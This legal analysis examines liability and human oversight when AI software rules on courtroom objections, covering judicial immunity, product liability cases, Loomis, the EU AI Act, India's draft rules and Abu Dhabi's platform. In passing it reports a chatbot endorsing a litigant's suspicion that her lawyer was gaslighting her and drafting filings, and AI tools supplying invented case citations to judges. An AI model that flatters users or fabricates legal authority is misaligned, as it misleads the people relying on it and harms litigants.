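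The Oklahoma judge who admitted using ChatGPT, and whose order cited two invented cases, falls between these examples. Dechert, writing on 4 December 2026, mentions no penalty. The judge's admission shows one advantage of an investigation, since someone can ask the judge directly. Litigants normally can't, and Chubut's highest court held that a judge need not account for how he reached a decision.

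The closest disciplinary precedent for complete delegation may be a 2007 case in which Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge who had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child for part of the Christmas holiday. The coin toss was not the only reason, since he had also made a woman lower her trousers in court to show an injury. A judge who let a program rule might defend himself by saying that the program, unlike a coin toss, is usually right. He would be in more trouble if he had promised not to delegate his decisions. Sarah Smith, a judge in Madison County, Illinois, has published a statement that she uses AI for research and editing but that her decisions are "never delegated to AI", according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. A litigant who could show that she had broken that promise would have a clear standard to cite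 in a complaint.

The European Union adds a remedy that pays money. Gerhard Köbler, a professor in Innsbruck, claimed a length-of-service bonus that Austria granted only for years spent at Austrian universities. Austria's top administrative court rejected his claim, and he sued the state, arguing that the court had misapplied EU law. In *Köbler v. Austria* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a state must compensate people for such errors if three conditions are met:

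1. the EU rule gives rights to individuals;
2. the court's breach is sufficiently serious, which for a court means a manifest infringement of the law;
3. the breach directly caused the loss.

Köbler himself got nothing, because the Austrian court's error was real but not manifest.

Under this doctrine the state pays, which largely protects the judge's independence, and the original judgment stands. But it covers only breaches of EU law by courts whose decisions nobody can appeal. Rules on admitting evidence are mostly national, so wrongly excluding a remark about a traffic light would rarely qualify. The United States has no general equivalent, although the federal government and many states compensate people who prove that they were wrongly convicted.

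### If no judge decided

Suppose a program makes final rulings on objections, wrongly excludes the neighbour's shout, and the plaintiff loses a $300,000 claim. One could reasonably object that immunity would then leave nobody accountable.

Financially, he would be no worse off than today. He could not have sued a human judge for the same mistake or, in most cases, the court. With automation, he might even be able to sue the contractor, because *Antoine* leaves it exposed to liability.

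The objection is stronger on matters other than money. In *Butz v. Economou* (1978), which extended immunity to officials who judge cases inside government agencies, the Supreme Court relied partly on the safeguards in the judicial process, such as opposing lawyers who expose errors and appeals that correct them. Judges also have careers and reputations to lose. An investigator can question Parlade, a disciplinary body can reprimand or remove her, and Nevada's voters can vote her out. A court can switch a program off, but doing so neither improves the program nor gives the plaintiff an explanation. If appeals courts also did not review the program's rulings closely, there would be little reason left to protect the people behind it.

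If the contractor had to pay for every mistake, it might adjust the software to favour whichever side is likelier to sue, to avoid lawsuits. Under the earlier assumption of four wrong rulings per trial, 1,000 trials would also produce 4,000 possible claims. For each claim, a second court would have to work out whether the first trial would have ended differently without the error. Judicial immunity is meant to prevent this endless reopening of cases.

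A court system could avoid some of this by accepting liability itself, as EU states must after *Köbler*, though with a lower threshold. For example, a legislature could make the court system pay both sides' costs of a retrial whenever an appeal court vacates a judgment because of a software error. The appeal court would already have decided that the error mattered, so nobody would need to prove that in a second lawsuit. The plaintiff would still have to find the witness again and persuade a new jury.

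## Can the developer be sued? A New Jersey risk score and the new product liability rules

In 2017 June Rodgers's son Christian was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial a few days earlier. New Jersey's courts were using the Public Safety Assessment, the risk formula that Dane County tested. Rodgers sued the foundation behind it, now called Arnold Ventures, claiming that the formula was a defective product.

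The Third Circuit, the federal appeal court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, ruled against her in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), holding that the formula was not a "product". New Jersey makes manufacturers and sellers strictly liable for defective products, so a victim need not prove carelessness, but its statute does not define "product". The judges borrowed a definition from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. It covers tangible goods distributed commercially, and other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way.

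The formula met neither requirement. Nobody distributed it commercially, which Rodgers had not disputed on appeal, and it was neither tangible nor comparable to something tangible. The court held that information, guidance and recommendations are not products, and added that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise serious free speech concerns.

The opinion does not bind later courts. Its reasoning about commerce would not help a company that sells courts a tool for ruling on objections, but its reasoning about recommendations might, because "hearsay, sustain" on a judge's screen is a recommendation. The trial judge had also stressed that the score "merely informs a judge's decision", according to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), and had found that Rodgers had not plausibly alleged a close enough causal link to the murder. The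 appeal court did not decide causation. A developer could not argue that its software only informs a judge's decision if the software ruled by itself.

### When an app counts as a product

Five years later, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a product liability claim against an AI company go ahead. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. The company argued that it offered a service, and that courts do not treat words and ideas as products.

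Garcia objected both to what the chatbots had said and to design choices, such as failing to check users' ages and making characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. The judge relied partly on a 2022 Florida ruling about the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver. The chatbot company also argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, but the judge was not prepared to accept that so early in the case.

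*Garcia* is one trial court's ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Courts elsewhere have split over whether social media platforms are products.

Under this distinction, a claim over a wrong ruling would depend on the cause of the error. Suppose the software excludes the neighbour's shout in the crossroads trial. If the company had left an out-of-date Rule 801 in the system, or the transcription dropped the "n't" from "didn't", the plaintiff could call that a design defect. If the software had the right law and the right words but concluded that the neighbour was no longer excited, he would be complaining about the content of its answer. A developer would call that an idea, as in *Rodgers*. The plaintiff could reply that a machine ruling is not an idea people are free to ignore, since the witness has to stop talking.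 No court appears to have decided the point.

### An insurer sues OpenAI

The closest American lawsuit over an AI system's legal work involves a chatbot that a litigant used. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America and gave up her right to sue over it again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she could not.

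According to the complaint Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed in March, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. The court denied it. The insurer says she filed 21 more motions in the old case and 44 motions, demands and similar papers in a new one, and that one filing cited a case that does not exist.

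The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre to abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026). In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports.

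The case was still pending in October, when Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, described the insurer's answer that product liability law makes a company responsible for its tools. Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent, because it also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice. The two positions seem compatible, since a legal textbook can help people without intending anything. But the defence works much better against claims that require knowledge or intent, such as interfering with a contract or assisting an abuse of process, because a tool arguably has neither. A claim that OpenAI designed the tool badly would not require knowledge or intent.

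Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is about product design, and that the invented citation was not the underlying failure. But strict liability would be hard to apply, because in American law it normally covers injuries to people and damage to property, and the insurer is asking for its legal costs. That may be why the insurer pleaded other claims.

The crossroads plaintiff would have the same difficulty. A car caused his injuries, and the software caused only the loss of a $300,000 verdict. He could sue the developer for negligence, but American courts seldom make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial losses. A client can recover such losses from a careless lawyer because the lawyer agreed to act for the client, but the developer of a court's software has no agreement with the parties.

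A wrongly convicted defendant, who has lost liberty as well as money, could try a federal civil rights suit if the developer had in effect been acting for the state. He would have to show that the error violated the Constitution, and most mistakes about evidence do not. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), he would also have to get his conviction overturned first.

### The European Union's new directive

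The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, which settles for European law the question on which Rodgers lost. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than the original text provided, and a 1985 law still governs older products. Member states have to pass their own laws by the same date, and some are late. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

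The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes information, such as media files, e-books and source code. A developer could argue that a suggested ruling is information too, though the suggestion comes from running the software, and the preamble expressly covers damage that software causes "through its execution".

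A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect. Judges consider its foreseeable uses, any ability to go on learning, and whether the manufacturer kept control of it, for instance by supplying updates. They do not ask whether it is fit for its purpose, so software that mistakes an excited utterance for inadmissible hearsay is not defective merely because it does its job badly. To call it unsafe, a judge would have to regard losing a case, or going to prison, as a safety risk. The later release of a better model would not by itself make the old one defective. But a manufacturer that can still update its software can't escape liability by proving that a fault arose after the sale.

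Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but they get help with the evidence. Once a claim is plausible, the judge can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has, and even to compile new documents. The judge must presume that the product was defective if:

1. the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required;
2. the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, which can include a legal duty to keep logs;
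3. an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. In an AI case, the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

### Whether a lost case is damage

None of this helps someone whose loss is not on the directive's closed list. Companies cannot claim, and individuals can claim only for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of private data. According to the preamble, pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. If the crossroads trial had taken place in the EU, the plaintiff's lost $300,000 would be a pure economic loss.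 He might argue that the money was compensation for an injury, but the software did not injure him.

Imprisonment is not on the list either. Suppose software wrongly excludes a defendant's alibi evidence and he spends two years in prison. If he develops depression and doctors diagnose it, he has suffered a personal injury. He could claim for treatment, wages lost through the illness and, where national law allows it, suffering. He could not claim wages lost only because he was in prison, and if he stayed well he would get nothing. The right to claim also normally expires ten years after the software reached the market, and an innocent person can take longer than that to clear their name.

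National law may offer a better claim, because the directive does not displace other kinds of claim. Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects liberty alongside life, health and property, but the claimant must prove intent or negligence. Section 839a covers a situation much like that of a courtroom adviser. A court-appointed expert who gives a false opinion, deliberately or through gross negligence, must compensate a party harmed by the resulting decision. A software company is not an appointed expert, but a legislature that wanted to make developers liable for bad advice to judges could start from that rule.

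The EU had planned to make claims based on fault easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts demand evidence from AI companies and, in some conditions, presume that their fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it did not expect governments to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. A year later, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Unlike with an explosion, though, the two sides would first argue about whether a wrong ruling had done any damage.

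Italy has gone ahead alone with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Italian law compensates "unjust damage" without limiting it to a fixed list of harms, so an Italian litigant who lost a case through a faulty AI ruling has at least an arguable claim. In Britain the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat AI systems as products, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

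### Proving that the ruling changed the verdict

Even where a lost case counts as damage, the plaintiff must show that he would otherwise have won, as a client must when suing a lawyer for malpractice.

Suppose the plaintiff had a 40% chance of winning without the neighbour's shout and a 55% chance with it, and that the shout could only have helped him. In 100 such trials without the shout, he would lose 60, and the shout would have won him 15 of those. So if he lost, the chance that the ruling cost him the verdict is 15 in 60, or 25%. Most legal systems would require more than 50%. To meet that standard, the shout would have had to raise his chance of winning from 40% to more than 70%, which few single remarks do. French courts sometimes compensate people for a lost chance, so he might recover a share of the money there.

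Even if the directive covered his loss, its presumptions would not help much with this. A judge presumes the causal link when the damage is typical of the defect, but most bad rulings do no harm, so a lost case is not a typical result of one. The relief for technical complexity addresses what happened inside the machine, whereas the unknown here is what twelve jurors would have done. In the United States, Federal Rule 606(b) largely prevents jurors from testifying about their deliberations when someone challenges a verdict, and they could only guess how they would have taken a remark they never heard.

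An appeal would narrow the claim further. If the appeal court found the error harmless, a second court would be very unlikely to accept that the error had decided the case. If the appeal court ordered a new trial and the plaintiff won it, he would have lost only time and the cost of trying the case twice. If he never appealed, the developer would argue that he should have. A claim for the whole verdict makes most sense when a fair retrial has become impossible, perhaps because the witness has died.

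Software repeats its errors, which would help with part of the proof. A plaintiff who could show that the program had made the same mistake about excited utterances in 1,000 trials would have little trouble establishing a defect, but he would still have to prove how the mistake affected his own trial.

An American developer whose software only made suggestions would also argue that the judge's decision to follow one broke the chain of causation. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the judge's carelessness would be no defence. However, fault by the claimant, or by anyone for whom the claimant is responsible, can reduce that liability. Those people might include a lawyer who saw the bad ruling on the screen and said nothing.

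### Loomis and the secret formula

A claimant who must prove a defect needs to examine the software, but American courts have let companies keep it secret in criminal cases. Eric Loomis faced charges over a 2013 drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

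Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company, Northpointe, kept COMPAS's weighting of factors a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check the answers about himself that went into the program, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds and would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But it required future reports to carry warnings, including one that the company's secrecy prevents anyone from learning how the program calculates its scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

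Checking the inputs has some value, and it would be easier with objections than it was for Loomis, because both sides hear the testimony and could compare it with the transcript the software received. But correct inputs do not show that a program weighs them sensibly. Loomis could have confirmed every answer and still not known how much his age had counted against him. The court warned judges about the problem but gave defendants no way to solve it.

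Publishing the formula would not be enough for a language model, because nobody can read the reason for a ruling out of billions of numbers. A party would learn more from access to the same version of the model, because an expert could then change one fact at a time and see when the ruling changed. For example, the expert could enter that the neighbour shouted ten seconds after the crash, then a minute, then ten minutes.

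Companies have reason to worry that rivals, or litigants hoping to game the software, would exploit that access. Judges in damages suits already address this with protective orders, which let a few named people see a secret but forbid them to reveal it, and the directive provides for similar limits. But a damages suit comes years after the trial, and during the trial there is no time to negotiate a protective order while a witness waits. Legislators can settle the question of access beforehand, as Idaho did in 2019 when it barred the makers of pretrial risk tools from using trade secrecy to resist a criminal defendant's demand for evidence.

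### What the contract leaves to the court

Who bears most of the financial risk would depend on the contract between the court system and its supplier. Commercial software contracts commonly make no promise of accuracy, exclude indirect losses and cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If a county paid $200,000 a year for the software and a fault forced 50 retrials that cost the county $20,000 each, the supplier would pay at most $200,000 of the $1 million under that cap, and taxpayers would pay the rest.

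A court system, especially a large one, has some bargaining power. It could demand a higher liability cap for recurring faults, proof of insurance and a promise that the supplier will cover any claims by litigants. Suppliers may instead ask the court to cover those claims, although many American states restrict what their agencies may agree to.

The litigant signs none of these contracts, so in the United States a liability cap would not ordinarily bind him. Under the directive, a contract cannot limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. It can affect how the companies divide the compensation afterwards, which matters because a court's supplier will often have built its tool on a larger company's model. In October 2025, OpenAI changed its terms to forbid users to rely on ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, and a supplier that ignored such a term would have a weak claim against the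 model's developer for its losses. The term would be a weaker defence against an injured person, because warnings cannot make a defective product safe and judges consider foreseeable use.

The court system could even be liable as a manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service takes on that liability. A court's technicians might do this by retraining the software on local rulings. A ministry that built its own system might also count as a manufacturer, since the definition includes people who develop a product for their own use, and the preamble mentions products made for publicly funded services. A sensible contract would therefore specify who may change the software's instructions.

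Because so few litigants could win damages, contract clauses that prevent errors may protect them better than clauses about money. The supplier could promise to update the system on the day a rule change takes effect, as with the December 2026 amendment to Rule 801. It could also promise to tell every court about any recurring error that one court reports, and to let parties' experts test the version that ruled in their case.

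A court that specifies the software's behaviour in detail may weaken later claims against the supplier. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a suit over the death of a Marine helicopter pilot, the Supreme Court protected contractors who follow reasonably precise government specifications and warn the government of dangers they know about. Lower courts disagree over whether that defence extends beyond military equipment.

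## Laws and court rules that keep a human in charge: the EU AI Act, India and Abu Dhabi

Many litigants harmed by a wrong ruling could not claim damages, and those who could would receive them only after the trial. Legislators and court administrators have put more effort into prevention, mainly by requiring a person to stay in charge of the software. The European Union has a binding law on this, India has published a detailed draft, and Abu Dhabi has promised human checks on a platform it is building.

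### Which court tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on others it classes as "high-risk". Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a), in the text Springlex reprints, covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law "to a concrete set of facts".

Ireland is a good test among EU countries because juries still decide serious criminal cases there and barristers object to questions much as American lawyers do. If a company sold Irish courts a tool that followed the testimony and put "hearsay, sustain" on the judge's screen, the tool would almost certainly be high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of official examples, includes a system that, like the objection tool, analyses the facts of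 a case, identifies the relevant law and suggests how it applies, though the objection tool would work faster.

The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that improve a person's finished work. The Commission would not exempt a tool that recommends whether a court should admit a case, even if staff review the recommendation later, because the recommendation is too close to the final decision. The same reasoning applies to recommendations on whether to admit evidence.

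Software that shows its view only after the judge has ruled, and only if it disagrees, would probably be high-risk too. The Commission exempts a program that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual points the draft missed, provided that it does not suggest how to answer them. Showing "overrule" after the judge has sustained an objection does suggest an answer. Developers would therefore gain no regulatory advantage from choosing the design that best preserves the judge's own first view.

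Tools that prompt lawyers to object fall outside point 8(a), because it covers only systems that work for a judicial authority. Live transcription also falls outside it, although the Commission accepts that a faulty transcript can affect fundamental rights. That could change if an AI system then used the transcript to make recommendations to the judge, as the objection tool would. Point 8(a) also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator would probably be high-risk if the association offered it in the EU.

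### A start date that moved to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including courts. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new date applies whether or not the standards are ready, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

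Courts may have much longer to comply. The Act covers a system already in service on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An Irish court that installed the objection tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for two years and eight months without the Act's main protections. The grace period applies to every copy of the same type and model, so once one court had the tool, the developer could keep selling identical copies to others.

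Few AI products stay unchanged for that long. Loading the new text of an evidence rule would probably not count as a significant change in design, but replacing the underlying language model probably would. A court that wanted to keep its exemption would then have a reason to stay with an older, less accurate model.

Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, it has required organisations that use AI to promote "AI literacy" among their staff, though the July 2026 law clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

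The postponement did not move the start date of Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, because it covered only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in another chapter. That date is 2 August 2026, according to an online copy of the Act that predates the change, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right covers decisions based on a high-risk system, and the provision that classes court tools as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, a litigant who asked for an explanation could be told that, legally, no high-risk court tools exist yet.

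### What the developer and the court must each do

Before selling the objection tool, the developer would have to complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the tool complies, attach the CE mark and register it. Afterwards, it would have to correct faults and keep any logs under its control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Developers of court tools carry out the assessment themselves. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessors currently assess only biometric systems, such as face recognition.

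Article 15 also requires the developer to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. This could be the Act's most useful contribution, because nobody has published an error rate for software that rules on objections. But its value would depend heavily on which test the developer chose. The hearsay questions in *LegalBench*, for example, leave out the exceptions, so a score on questions like these would be of little use to a judge ruling on an excited utterance, which is one of those exceptions.

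Human oversight comes under Article 14. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
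- stop the system.

A short training course and a button that blanks the screen might satisfy most of this, but the word "effectively" is harder to satisfy. If a suggestion appears just before a witness answers, the judge can reject it but may not have time to decide whether to. The developer would reply that the judge always has the last word, but the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial also had it, and used it often without making better decisions.

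Article 14 also requires only that the judge be able to remember automation bias, which is different from resisting it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between developers and deployers for reducing this bias. The developer controls how the screen looks, but the court, as the deployer, controls how many objections a judge must deal with in an afternoon, which may matter just as much.

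Under Article 26, the court, as deployer, must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and suspend it if it creates a risk (Steptoe, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems*, 2024). Public authorities also have a registration duty and may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database (European Commission, *Article 26*). Under Article 27, a public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

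Two of the court's duties would directly help a litigant. The court must tell people when it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, so a judge could not use the system in secret. The court must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to Klarvo's *Article 26 checklist*. Six months is too short for many appeals, but Article 26 also calls for a period that suits the system's purpose. For a tool that rules on evidence, that ought to mean until the last appeal is over.

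A developer or deployer that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% is for banned practices. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so the court might pay nothing. The litigant gets none of the money. He can complain to a national regulator, but the regulator may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity, so it could order changes to the tool while leaving the ruling in place.

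Once court tools count as high-risk, Article 86 would let a person affected by a ruling ask the court for an explanation. Its first paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, provides for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A ruling that excluded a defendant's only alibi witness would probably qualify, but one that excluded a single remark out of many might not. An explanation would not change the ruling, though it could support an appeal.

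### Could software rule alone in the EU?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists the banned practices, does not mention machine judges. Recital 61 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, accepts that AI may support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital only guides the interpretation of the articles and cannot create a prohibition by itself.

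Article 14 does not clearly fill the gap, because it requires that someone be able to override the system, not that someone approve each output. It has no approval rule for courts like the one it sets for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Deployers of those systems may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

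The Act might therefore allow software to rule on objections with a judge stepping in only when a lawyer asks, since the judge could still reverse any ruling. Software whose rulings nobody at the trial could change would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 or the recital.

The firmer obstacles to AI rulings are outside the Act. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal. EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, although a national law with suitable safeguards can authorise one. National law can also be stricter. Italian law, for example, reserves decisions on evidence to the judge. Article 34 of Ireland's constitution requires judges to administer justice, which would leave little room for an AI to rule on objections.

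### India's draft rules

India's draft is much more specific about courts. The Supreme Court of India's AI committee released the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 15 July. The rules are not yet in force. Chief Justice Surya Kant still called them a draft on 1 October, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). Once the rules are final, the Chief Justice of India and the chief justice of each High Court would choose when they take effect, so neighbouring states could begin at different times.

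No authority may relax the prohibitions in Regulation 20. A court may not reach any judicial outcome through an algorithm alone, and the draft defines an outcome to include an order or a finding of fact or law. Whether the neighbour was still excited when he shouted is a finding of fact, so a machine could not rule on that objection by itself. The draft also bans risk scores for any purpose, including bail and the credibility of witnesses, so Dane County's experiment would be illegal in an Indian court.

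The permitted uses include legal research, translation, scheduling and summarising documents. Courts may also use automatic transcription, but an officer must review each transcript and certify its accuracy. The list is only illustrative and does not include tools that suggest rulings on objections, so a court would need prior written approval, with reasons, to use one. It might well get that approval, because the draft sets a presumption in favour of responsible adoption and requires written reasons for refusing a tool as well.

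Explainability could be the greater obstacle. The draft requires the reasoning, factors and weightings behind an output to be explained in terms that a person without technical knowledge can understand. A language model can write such an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Regulation 20 bans unexplainable systems wherever they may materially affect someone's rights, whereas regulation 7 only restricts them and requires closer scrutiny. Read strictly, the ban could exclude every large language model from the courtroom. The committee surely did not intend this, since it encourages "innovation over restraint".

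Under the draft's definition, a human in the loop must review, supervise and verify the output, and must keep the final authority. But regulation 8 lets the responsible officer skip the verification by recording the reasons in writing. That might work for a long research memo. For an objection, writing down the reasons would take longer than checking the output, so a hurried judge would be tempted to do neither.

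Indian judges would have more time than American ones. Indian courts now hold almost no jury trials, and in 2021 the Supreme Court told criminal trial judges to decide objections to questions during the testimony or, failing that, when the witness finishes testifying. A judge who waited until then could read the software's reasons, look up the exception and ask both lawyers about it.

An officer who makes a decision with AI's help is "exclusively" responsible for it, and cannot use a hallucination or the system's opacity as an excuse for a plainly wrong decision. Contracts must require suppliers to cover the court's liability for harm caused by defects in their software, and must divide liability for errors between court and supplier. Under such terms, a supplier would find it difficult to keep the usual liability cap of a year's fees.

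The litigant's own remedy is narrower. Someone harmed by a prohibited use of AI can apply to the court where it happened, which can make any order it thinks fit. If an approved tool suggests the wrong ruling and the judge carelessly accepts it, that does not necessarily breach regulation 20, and the litigant is left with an ordinary appeal. The draft keeps other legal remedies open but leaves in place the statutes that protect Indian judges from being sued.

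One provision addresses the risk of the same fault recurring in every courtroom. Officers must immediately report any error in a court's AI tool that could have legal consequences. The High Court concerned must then share its findings with all the other High Courts and a national body. But if the tool repeatedly mishandled excited utterances, a judge would have to notice the error before this process could begin.

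India's courts have already dealt with such failures without waiting for the rules. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* describes a case in which a trial court relied on invented precedents, which the Supreme Court called "misconduct", not a mere error in deciding. On 2 September 2026 the Supreme Court cancelled a customs penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees (425.27 crore) on a diamond trader. The customs official had relied on precedents that did not exist or that he had misdescribed, apparently because of AI, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). The penalty had already survived one review by judges, when the Gujarat High Court dismissed the trader's appeal in January.

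Some High Courts have their own rules. The Kerala High Court bars generative AI from drafting judgments and requires a person to countersign all AI output, Mondaq reports. It has also made an AI tool compulsory for recording witness statements across the state, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran. Kerala's courts therefore already have the live text that an objection tool would need, but the countersigning rule would be awkward to follow in the middle of a question.

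### Abu Dhabi's platform

Abu Dhabi has announced the most ambitious system of the three. Its Judicial Department plans a single AI platform for the whole course of a case, from legal research to support for the decision. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026) reported in July that the first phase would start in September and the rollout would take 18 months, which would run to about March 2028. The platform is to operate "under full human supervision and validation". LexisNexis' *UAE launch of world first fully integrated AI powered judicial platform* (2026), summarizing a Gulf News report, adds that final judgments will remain under full human oversight.

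Those announcements describe intentions and do not establish that the first phase began on time. The services known to be running are more modest. The department already offers AI-powered notary and authentication services, and in the first half of 2025 it handled 778,712 electronic requests and more than 295,000 virtual hearings, according to Gulf News. Officials have also reviewed projects that would automate parts of prosecutions, travel bans and enforcement, according to Gulf News' *New digital systems automate prosecutions, travel bans and enforcement procedures*. A travel ban can do a person more immediate harm than most rulings on evidence, so the meaning of "validation" matters at least as much for travel bans as for judgments.

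Taken literally, "full validation" would require a person to confirm every output, which is stricter than anything in the AI Act. The department's public statements do not define the term, so it could mean that a judge rereads each draft against the file, or that a judge quickly approves 60 drafts in a morning. Abu Dhabi's main courts work largely from written submissions and have no juries, so experience with the platform will probably be more informative about drafting judgments than about rulings given while a witness waits.

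### How much human control is enough

A task force of judges and officials produced interim guidance on AI for the US federal courts in July 2025. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It advises users to verify all AI output independently, says they are accountable for work done with AI, and asks them to consider whether to disclose that work. It leaves detailed policy to individual courts. Robert Conrad, who directs the courts' administrative office, described the guidance to Senator Grassley that October, when Grassley was asking about Judge Wingate's order. Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity in the same month the guidance came out, so the episode does not show whether the guidance works.

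UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines on using AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. They set out 15 principles, including human oversight, transparency and auditability, and treat AI as support for judges, not a substitute. They are not binding, but a country without its own rules could use them as a starting point.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the human must do | Minimum time to review | Record of the review |
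|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, but the main duties for court tools start in December 2027 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | None | Automatic system logs; no duty to record each judge's check |
| India's draft | Not in force | Review, supervise and verify, with final authority | None | Written reasons for *not* verifying; certificates for transcripts |
| Abu Dhabi's platform | Announced, with a phased rollout | "Supervise and validate", undefined | None announced | None announced |
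| US interim guidance | Advice to federal courts | Verify output independently; do not delegate core functions | None | None required |
| UNESCO guidelines | Voluntary | Keep oversight and the decision | None | General call for auditability |

None of the five sets a minimum time for human review. A compulsory ten-second pause for each of 200 rulings would add only about 33 minutes to a long trial. But a judge can spend the pause waiting for a button to light up rather than considering the ruling, and a witness who has already started answering will not wait for it to end.

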